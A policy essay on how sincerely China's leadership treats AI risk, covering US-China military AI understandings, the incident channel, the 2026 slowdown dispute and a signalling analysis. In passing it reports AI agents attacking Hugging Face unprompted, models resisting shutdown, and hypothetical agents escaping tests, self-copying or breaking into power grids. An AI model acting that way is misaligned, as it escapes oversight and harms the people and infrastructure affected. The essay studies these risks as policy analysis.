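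The military record gives this argument considerable support. Xi has repeatedly told the PLA to move faster. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, which gives China a reason to take risks that the leading power might avoid. The experts in Bresnick's study mostly complained about obstacles to using AI, and better testing would let the PLA use more of it. Even the article by Rong and Hu had an editor's afterword saying that "no one can halt" technological development. The PLA is also buying the kinds of systems it writes about. According to Lim, a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* study of thousands of PLA procurement requests found prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support.

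The best argument against the claim that China is reckless about AI risk is that the Party demands absolute command of the army. A machine that could start a war by itself would threaten that command as much as a disobedient general would. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* describes a team that gave an AI supreme command in computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. The AI has that authority only in simulations, because in China "the Party commands the gun", and real command belongs to the Central Military Commission.

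Party control does not necessarily preserve a role for officers' judgement, though. The procurement study suggested that China's leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and may use AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Xi could keep the decision to go to war and still let software do much of his generals' work. *PLA Daily* rejects this, but mainly on professional grounds. Lim found that arguments about commanders and the battlefield outnumbered arguments about Party control by more than 20 to one. He cautioned, however, that officers may use professional language to defend a political position.

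The disagreement depends partly on what "restraint" means. PLA writers support limits on what machines may decide, and the Party has its own reasons to enforce some of them. SCSP is right that these writers show hardly any sign of wanting to develop military AI more slowly. The limits they support concern the use of force and would not prevent a laboratory from training a dangerous model.

### Agreements with the United States

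In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint limit on military AI, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement had no means of verification and did not cover AI that advises the people who make the decision, so a false warning from such a system could still lead a human to launch missiles. Xi also gave up little by agreeing, since the Party already insists on controlling the weapons itself.

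Two years later, Xi and President Trump reached a broader understanding at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The details come from a television appearance the next day by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He later spoke only of not launching a "major military operation" without a human.

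The difference between these versions matters because an understanding that covers every military decision would bar a drone from choosing and attacking a truck by itself, while one that covers only major operations would let a commander approve an offensive and leave each attack within it to machines. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour is involved in every strike but may have little control over any of them.

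jacquesthibs describes the Chinese account as short and adding little detail, so Bessent's description remains the main evidence of what Xi accepted. jacquesthibs also quotes Trump as promising "joint guardrails" on AI. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. The two governments could work out the details in the AI dialogue that they had agreed to set up in September.

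## Whether China would agree to slow down or share warnings

Scott Bessent, who leads the new AI dialogue for the United States, has made the fifth part of the recklessness claim himself. "We can't pause," he told an audience on 8 September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the remark and argues that the administration should at least ask China.

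Restraint can mean four things, and they would cost China very different amounts:

- **Talks** cost little more than officials' time.
- **Incident warnings** would require a government to admit a failure to its main rival, perhaps before it understood what had gone wrong.
- **Shared safety standards** would require companies in both countries to run similar tests, and perhaps to show foreigners the results.
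- **A slower pace** would mean giving up, at least for a time, abilities that China wants for its economy and armed forces.

China has held talks, agreed in principle to share warnings, and proposed shared standards of its own. In September 2026, it dismissed a call to slow down.

### Chinese proposals for world AI governance

In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi called for human control of AI, a risk-based testing system, and discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI. He also said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and condemned "exclusive groups" that hold others back.

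Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of frontier AI, alongside the United States. The signatories promised research and further meetings but accepted no limits. The next day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies on testing models before release.

Premier Li Qiang made a more concrete proposal in Shanghai in July 2025, calling for a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In an action plan published the same day, China asked governments to share information about threats, prepare joint emergency responses and work towards a widely accepted safety framework. The first initiative, two years earlier, had mentioned standards but not warnings.

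The organisation, founded a year later, has so far focused on training and infrastructure. The Center for American Progress describes it as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. A country's decision to join may therefore be as much about suppliers as about safety policy.

China would probably accept common safety standards if it helped to write them. Its proposals are weaker evidence that it would restrain its AI development, because none of them limits how capable AI may become. They also ask for things China wants anyway, such as an end to American technology restrictions.

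### The Geneva talks

China and the United States agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI and met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes "modest". Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says the talks produced no significant results, although the two sides identified some critical areas of risk.

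One reason was that the delegations did not match. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted to politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the CAC and three other Chinese agencies with real responsibility for AI took part, but only in supporting roles.

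Geopolitechs also argues that Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing AI risk, while Beijing treated them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used talks on climate change. A government with that aim will agree to talk about AI whether or not it is worried about AI, so China's readiness to talk is little evidence of how it sees the danger.

The statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons was a very small agreement. According to Asialink, it still took more than a year to negotiate, partly because it would reveal a difference between China and Russia.

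### The dispute over a slowdown

*Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. According to Semafor, Bessent described a narrow aim, which was to work out "best practices" for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists and criminals.

Around the beginning of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a commentary that many readers took as a list of China's conditions. The first was that the two sides distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was that any rules apply equally to American companies. CCTV asked why Washington should expect China to restrict its models before it had investigated companies such as Anthropic and subjected them to outside audits.

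The Center for American Progress argues that the United States already meets much of the second condition. Federal officials had delayed or restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI that summer but exempted Chinese open-weight models from the same process. Illinois will require outside audits of large developers from 2028. But the federal process is secret, so Chinese officials cannot check how strictly the United States applies it.

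Then Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He did not want to halt training. He wanted to gain perhaps a year or two for safety work, in three steps:

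1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and find ways to verify compliance.

Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call. More than 1,300 employees of large AI companies had already signed a similar letter in July.

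China entered the plan only at the third step, and on unattractive terms. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) points out that Amodei also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and to continue export controls on chips. A Chinese official could fairly read this as a request to slow down while staying behind.

The Foreign Ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Global Times complained about containment. Neither said what China would do under different terms. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, noted that the dismissal coincided with China's own warnings, since Chen Yixin's essay on AI risks appeared the same weekend. Framework 3.0 followed on the Monday. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that Amodei and the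 Chinese government had "more common ground than people might assume".

President Trump also rejected the call. In the week after the essay, he described fears of extinction from AI as a "hoax", and he later said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both presidents had rejected the appeals to slow down by the time they met in Washington. Anyone who calls China's leaders reckless for that refusal would have to say the same of Trump.

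### The dialogue and the incident channel

The first round of the new dialogue took place before the Washington summit, as part of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry announced this on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Including AI in the trade negotiations put it in talks that both presidents cared about, but it also meant that either side could trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs. Neither Bessent's Treasury Department nor China's Commerce Ministry tests AI models.

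At the summit, held during Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to continue their AI dialogue, with another round by November, and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

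The name is misleading because Trump had decided that the American government should call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The dialogue therefore covers AI in general, not only systems far more capable than people. The White House says that both leaders agreed to use the term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese announcement, confirms the dialogue and the channel but refers only to "artificial intelligence". The discrepancy is harmless in itself, but it is a reason to be cautious about American accounts of what Xi has accepted.

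An incident channel could be very useful. Suppose an agent built by a Chinese company escapes from a test and breaks into an American electricity network. This would look like a Chinese attack to American officials, who might prepare to retaliate. A quick message that nobody had ordered the attack, with instructions for blocking the agent, could prevent retaliation. AI Safety in China summarises a scholar's warning that governments might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

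Neither government has published the details that would determine whether the channel would work this way. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

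Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That definition would let each government decide that an embarrassing accident at home did not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified because both companies involved were American, although China would have learned a great deal from an early account.

The American government also rejects global governance of AI, which China has asked for since 2023. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

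### What the Shenzhen meeting added

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a first step towards shared standards. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

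Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but Xinhua's account does not mention one. The most specific result was the understanding about human involvement in military decisions.

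The United States also showed that there was much it would not concede. Three days before the meeting, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

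Officials have therefore held at least one round of the dialogue, in September. It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have held a session there without announcing it.

### Three explanations for the refusal

China's leaders may not think the danger is serious enough to justify slowing down. Eric Xu's remark that Chinese developers should speed up until they can feel the risks fits this explanation, as does the word "fearmongering". Xi's speeches and TC260's frameworks do not fit it well. Scott Singer also told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States sufficiently regulates its most advanced models. They would have less reason to raise this if they thought runaway AI was a fantasy.

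The Center for American Progress suggests that Party leaders worry more about American laboratories than Chinese ones, because they believe they can control the Chinese ones. An American system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule. If this is right, China's leaders could believe AI is dangerous and still see no need to slow their own companies.

Chinese officials may believe AI is dangerous but suspect that a slowdown would make American superiority permanent. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia told The Guardian that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not accept a pause shaped by American companies. A Chinese commentator named Chen, quoted by Asia Times, says the United States is using the talks to promote rules that would lock other countries into "permanent disadvantage". Much of the evidence for this suspicion comes from American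 advocates. Anthropic, for example, argued in its scenarios for 2028 that cooperation with China on safety would be most likely after America had defended its advantage in computing power.

China may be willing to slow down in exchange for concessions but have no reason to state its terms early. The commentator Chen says China's real concern is access to technology and looser export controls. He also predicted that Washington's containment policy would become more obvious after the November midterm elections, and the new chip restrictions came 13 days after the vote. This explanation is hard to test because a government that is bargaining and one that is merely suspicious would both complain about export controls.

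Suspicion best explains the events of September. China objected to one plan, whose author openly wanted to preserve the American lead, and CCTV's conditions concerned fairness more than whether the risk exists. But each of the three views may have supporters among Chinese officials. A leadership that puts development first might also believe in the danger and trust the terms, yet still decide that agreeing would sacrifice too much development.

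### What China might do if offered equal limits

A better test would be an offer of limits that applied equally to both countries and that each could verify. "Equal" is harder to define than it sounds. Suppose American models are six months ahead at today's speed:

- If both countries stop, China remains six months of work behind for as long as the pause lasts.
- If both develop AI at half the speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but China now needs 12 months to reach the level that American models have today.
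- If both agree never to exceed a fixed level of ability, such as that of today's best American model, China can catch up and then both stop.

The first two options treat the countries equally but preserve the American lead. The third removes that lead, so American officials would probably resist it. China's response to each offer would help distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | Both slow down equally | Both stop at the same ceiling | Warnings and shared tests |
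|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Refuse | Accept while it restrains only Americans, then try to raise the ceiling | Accept, but put little work into them |
| Suspicion of a frozen lead | Refuse | Accept, if inspectors can check American laboratories too | Accept and help to design them |
| Bargaining | Ask for chips in return | Ask for chips in return, even though the terms are fair | Agree slowly, in exchange for something |

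China's agreement to a ceiling on AI development would be only limited evidence that it is willing to slow down, because a country that is behind benefits from a limit that its rival reaches first. China's behaviour once its own models reached the ceiling would be much stronger evidence.

An agreement that both sides wanted could also fail over verification. Inspectors would need to see how companies use their largest data centres, which may contain commercial and military secrets. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civil nuclear sites there under a treaty. The precedent is only partial, because those inspections cover facilities that China has offered, and uranium is easier to account for than AI research. But it shows that the Party can tolerate foreign inspectors when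 it considers the arrangement worthwhile.

Some Chinese experts would rather start with limited cooperation. The scholar cited by AI Safety in China calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and prefers exchanges on evaluation, joint exercises and incident communication. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, proposes starting with misuse by non-state actors, especially in hacking and biology. The CISS proposal is close to what Bessent asked for in May, so an agreement on it would be little evidence of whether China is willing to slow down.

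Nobody in power has made China an equal offer, and even Amodei has not proposed one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he welcomed the incident channel but still wanted to hold "the line on export controls", and he called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits on rapid AI development. China could agree to that work without slowing down, so a refusal would be harder to attribute to fear of falling further behind.

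## How Western China specialists judge the record

Foreign governments can rely on a Chinese offer of warnings or shared standards only if China's leaders mean what they say about AI risk. Western specialists work from many of the same speeches, frameworks and laws, and they seldom dispute the contents. They disagree about how much a government reveals when it makes statements that require no sacrifice. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also argue that China's political system makes technological disasters more likely, whether or not its leaders are sincere.

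### Hopeful and sceptical readings

The most hopeful reading comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI and does not specialise in China. In an April 2026 memo, MIRI lists 11 items as evidence that the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures want to "coordinate on the problem of AI". All but one, the Third Plenum Decision, had an at least partly foreign audience, as Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos did. Three items are the views of scholars who do not speak for the government, and none of the 11 limits what a Chinese laboratory may build. MIRI also has a reason to look for encouraging signs, because its campaign for an international halt could hardly succeed without China.

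Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment see real and growing concern about AI risk in China, but mostly among experts, and they find that institutions have been slow to act on it. In a 2024 Carnegie article, Matt Sheehan traced this concern back to about 2020. One of his early examples was a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence and ways to control it, co-written by Gao Wen, the government adviser who told a forum in December 2026 that development was "paramount". A year after Sheehan's article, Singer and Sheehan still found that progress was slow and largely limited to scientific experts. The Carnegie team warned in AI Frontiers against treating this progress as evidence of "a high absolute level of concern or action". They noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of Chinese company commitments, in July 2025.

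Gao's two positions are compatible, since a person can take a danger seriously and still oppose a slowdown. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) found that Chinese technology and policy circles had responded to the September appeals much as Americans had, with scepticism rather than rejection.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is more sceptical. It considers the Chinese debate to be about speed and Party control, with frontier risk marginal to it. SCSP has a stake in how Americans see the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names it among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on competition with China. Alex Colville of China Media Project doubts that the two countries are discussing the same thing. He considers key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety "fundamentally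 unsafe by the standards of freer societies", because they include control of information.

Concordia AI offers a Chinese view written largely for Western readers. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile of its founder, describes it as a social enterprise in Beijing. Tse is also affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, an August 2025 article for *Time*, he attacked an argument he often heard in America: "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" He called this logic flawed and said it gives cover for a reckless race.

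Concordia AI's newsletter closely tracks the rank of the officials China sends to AI summits. It considered it a significant step up when China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit in 2025, after sending a vice minister to Bletchley in 2023. It also reports disappointing news, noting after the legislature's 2025 session that the government's work report did not address AI safety at all. Concordia AI works with Chinese laboratories and companies and needs the authorities' tolerance, so it has more to lose than a Washington think tank if it criticises Beijing, but its staff also hear things that outsiders do not.

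### The argument from China's political system

Bill Drexel, then at CNAS, and his colleague Hannah Kelley begin their May 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, with Chernobyl. People in the Cold War mainly feared nuclear war, but the worst nuclear catastrophe of the period was an accident at a Soviet power station, which the government then handled badly. Drexel and Kelley expect AI accidents to follow a similar pattern and consider the danger "most severe in China".

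In Drexel and Kelley's account, disasters grow because local officials hide problems. An official who reports one may lose his post, so he keeps quiet and his superiors respond late. Censors then keep the public from learning what happened, which removes the pressure for reform. Drexel and Kelley call the result "disaster amnesia". People who never hear about accidents become too optimistic about new technology, and a government in a hurry to catch up takes advantage of their optimism.

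Their best evidence for the first half of this account comes from epidemics. In the 1990s at least a million Chinese people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials suppressed early reports for years. Many of those officials were later promoted. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. It then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up. In January 2020 it still took weeks to acknowledge that COVID-19 spread between people, and by then seven million people had left Wuhan.

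Drexel and Kelley cite three cases to show that the public forgets: poisoned toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and the collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou in 2011. Each caused an outcry and promises of reform, but in their view did little for public safety. As evidence of haste, they cite the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise rapidly, in which about 30 million people starved. They also describe a rocket that hit a Chinese town in 1996, when China was rushing into the commercial satellite business. He Jiankui, who secretly edited the genes of human embryos in 2018, is their example of a scientist who expected praise for taking a risk that others would not.

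For AI, they add a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. They also argue that a country trying to catch up usually accepts more risk than the leader does.

Drexel developed the argument in two later reports. In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), he and Caleb Withers call the "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes will begin in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risk. They define a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and that the state at first cannot manage, a threshold well short of human extinction. Their claim is a forecast, since they also say that AI had not yet significantly changed the risk of catastrophe in any field. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel acknowledges China's regulations but still considers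 the country's poor safety culture probably the greatest source of risk. He suggests that spreading American AI more widely than Chinese AI may do more good than limited safety agreements.

This argument would hold even if Xi were shown to be sincere. Suppose an AI agent at a provincial power company begins copying itself to other machines. An engineer tells a manager, who hopes to fix the problem before anyone in Beijing hears of it. China's leaders may have excellent emergency plans and fully intend to warn Washington through the new incident channel, but they cannot do so if nobody has told them about the incident.

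### Replies to the argument

Drexel and Kelley anticipated the objection that China regulates AI more than America does. They replied that most Chinese rules serve to keep companies obedient and competitive and to suppress information that threatens the regime. The CAC's filing tests largely support this view, since they concentrate on political answers. Drexel and Kelley also anticipated the objection that China's models were less dangerous because China lagged behind, and replied that developers can copy and modify other people's systems. That objection was much weaker by late 2026, because Chinese models were only months behind.

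Their choice of cases is easier to criticise. They list Chinese disasters but do not compare how often disasters happen in China and elsewhere, or count the dangerous technologies that China has managed well. China runs more than 50 nuclear power reactors and has had no accident on the scale of Chernobyl, while Japan, a democracy, had the Fukushima accident. The Great Leap Forward was a policy that the top leader imposed on the country, so it is little evidence of how engineers handle a new machine. The epidemics are much closer to the AI case, and COVID-19 is the most troubling of them because the government had spent heavily to avoid repeating its mistake in an earlier epidemic.

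Some of China's AI record since 2023 does not fit "disaster amnesia". TC260, the standards committee, has published a list of ways models reportedly resist shutdown, and a Chinese group has published unflattering tests of DeepSeek's models. But these publications covered test results and other people's incidents, and no one yet knows how a provincial official would behave after an AI accident with Chinese victims. California law requires serious incidents to be reported, which is the kind of safeguard Drexel and Kelley would expect an open society to adopt after a scare.

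Drexel and Kelley also concede that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in developing new AI capabilities. Their point gained support in the summer of 2026, when an American company's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the most capable models are the most likely to surprise their developers, the United States may have the first accident, and China may handle a later one worse.

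In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* (2023), the two researchers also doubted China's sincerity. When Joe Webster asked whether anyone in China was warning about the dangers, Kelley questioned China's support for international standards: "Is it all for show?" Drexel thought it unwise to expect China to follow international norms without solid verification, and wanted the United States to monitor Chinese AI laboratories as it already monitors some Chinese biological and nuclear sites.

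### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, do not bind the sender and cannot be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a sender who knows something the receiver does not and chooses a message, after which the receiver takes an action that affects them both. They showed that cheap talk can be informative, but that it becomes vaguer as the two sides' interests diverge, and that beyond a certain point the receiver should ignore it.

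Their main numerical example can be adapted to AI diplomacy. Suppose that Beijing's worry about catastrophic risk lies between 0 and 1, and that Washington considers every level equally likely. Washington wants its concessions to match Beijing's worry, so it would concede 0.6 if the worry were 0.6. Beijing always wants 0.1 more than the matching concession. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and Washington cannot believe an exact figure from Beijing.

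Beijing can credibly convey only whether its worry is above or below 0.3. Washington answers "low" with concessions of 0.15 and "high" with 0.65, the middle of each range. A government whose worry is exactly 0.3 wants concessions of 0.4, which is equally far from both answers. A less worried government does better by saying "low", because 0.15 is closer to what it wants than 0.65 is. If Beijing wants concessions at least 0.25 above what Washington would choose, no message is credible.

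China has often delivered its warnings to foreigners together with complaints about export controls, so Washington has reason to suspect a large gap. Xiaomeng Lu's point about foreign audiences, in DigiChina's forum on Xi's Shanghai speech, suggests another motive. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had signed a call for "red lines" on AI in 2025. China's leaders gain by seeming to share such concerns, especially in countries where Chinese companies hope to sell AI.

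James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways a government can make itself more believable. It can sink costs by spending resources it will not get back, as when it mobilises troops. It can also tie its hands, so that it will suffer later if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public promise that voters will remember. Either method can separate serious governments from bluffers, because bluffers are less willing to accept these losses. In AI policy, a large budget for testing dangerous capabilities would be a sunk cost. A law requiring the CAC to block any model that failed those tests would tie the government's hands.

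### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A government counts as sincere if it would give up something valuable to reduce catastrophic AI risk. An observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that China's leaders are sincere, and imagines 200 governments, half of them sincere.

Of the 100 sincere governments, 95 would give a speech warning about AI, but so would 80 of the 100 insincere ones, because it requires no sacrifice and makes them look responsible. Since 95 of the 175 governments that give the speech are sincere, hearing it raises the observer's estimate that a government is sincere from 50% to about 54%.

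Governments much more rarely do something that sets back their own companies, such as holding back a leading company's best model until it passes a test of whether it helps with biological weapons. Suppose that 40 of the sincere governments and five of the insincere ones would do it. Then the estimated chance that a government acting this way is sincere rises to 40 in 45, or about 89%.

The absence of a costly act is weaker evidence than its presence, because a sincere government may be slow, may lack the necessary testers or may think the time has not come. If 60 sincere governments and 95 insincere ones do nothing, an observer who sees no costly act should lower the estimated chance that a government is sincere only to about 39%.

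A long list of statements can be weaker evidence than it looks. MIRI's 11 items would together raise the estimate to about 87% if they were independent and each resembled the speech in the example, but they are far from independent. A government that wants to look responsible at the United Nations also wants to look responsible at Davos, so each speech after the first few adds little.

The specialists disagree partly about these invented percentages. An optimist thinks few insincere governments would warn about losing control of AI, since the warning might encourage critics at home or lead to demands for inspection, while a sceptic thinks nearly all insincere governments would.

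### The record sorted by cost and audience

| Item | Main audience | Cost to whoever did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding's warning at Davos, 2025 | Foreign | Almost none |
| Agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Foreign | Little, since the Party already insisted on control |
| CnAISDA's launch, 2025 | Mainly foreign | Little; no staff or budget of its own |
| Companies' AIIA commitments, 2024 | Domestic and foreign | Little; no penalties |
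| Xi's Shanghai speech, 2026 | Foreign and domestic | Little; some embarrassment if nothing follows |
| Third Plenum Decision, 2024 | Domestic | Some; officials must produce an oversight system |
| TC260's frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Mainly domestic | Some; experts' time and possible later duties for companies |
| CAC's filing tests, since 2023 | Domestic | High for companies, but mainly for the sake of political control |
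| DeepSeek's outside evaluation, 2026 | Customers and regulators | Moderate; a fee and the risk of embarrassment |
| Moonshot's removal of hacking data, 2026 | Customers and governments | Moderate; a less useful model |

The government was willing to delay its own companies' products for the filing tests. This is good evidence that it cares about what chatbots say about politics, but hardly any evidence that it cares about the risks of biological weapons or runaway AI.

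The last two actions in the table concern severe risks, but companies took them, so they are better evidence about Moonshot and DeepSeek than about Xi. They may still be slight evidence about the government, because Singer and Sheehan think Chinese developers have become more hesitant to depart from norms that the Party has only hinted at. A company that publicly weakens its own model's hacking skills probably does not expect officials to object.

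The table lists no act by China's central government that was both expensive and aimed mainly at catastrophic risk. The American government would also have trouble naming such an act of its own, although it delayed some models in 2026.

### Where Party documents fall

A Central Committee decision is some evidence of what the leadership intends, even though it is easy to write, because its main readers are officials whose careers depend on carrying it out. If the leadership put AI oversight into the Third Plenum Decision without meaning it, some of those officials would waste effort on it, and others would learn to take the next decision less seriously. The leadership also had little to gain from impressing foreigners with half a sentence near the end of an article on public security. Sheehan and Singer reason similarly when they give Framework 2.0 more weight because its readers are mainly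 Chinese.

Even a vague slogan from the centre can have large effects. Before the State Council turned "AI Plus" into a detailed policy, Singer and Sheehan described it as a "policy meme", a rallying cry that assigned no duties to anyone. Liaoning Province still responded with a target of building an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The response to the Third Plenum's sentence on safety has been real but much weaker. AI safety entered the national emergency plan and lists of planned standards. Concordia AI also noted that the annual report of the NDRC, the economic planning agency, mentioned building safety and ethics into AI research and development for the first time in 2025.

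In the invented example, an observer might suppose that 60 of the sincere governments and 30 of the insincere ones would put such a sentence into a binding Party document. The estimated chance that the government is sincere would then rise from 50% to about 67%. That rise is much larger than a speech abroad would produce and much smaller than holding back a model would.

Two features of the Decision lower this figure. Officials can satisfy a call for "oversight systems" by supervising almost anything, including political content, so the sentence doesn't commit anyone to act on catastrophic risk in particular. Fearon's method also requires an audience that can punish a broken promise. Chinese voters cannot remove Xi, and few people in the Party could hold him to a commitment half a sentence long. Xi approved the Decision and would risk almost nothing by ignoring it, although a lower official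 who did so would be taking a risk.

China's next steps may provide better evidence. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati suggested watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or to a tighter grip on the industry. New research on loss of control would be the better sign, because the Party has many other reasons to tighten its grip.
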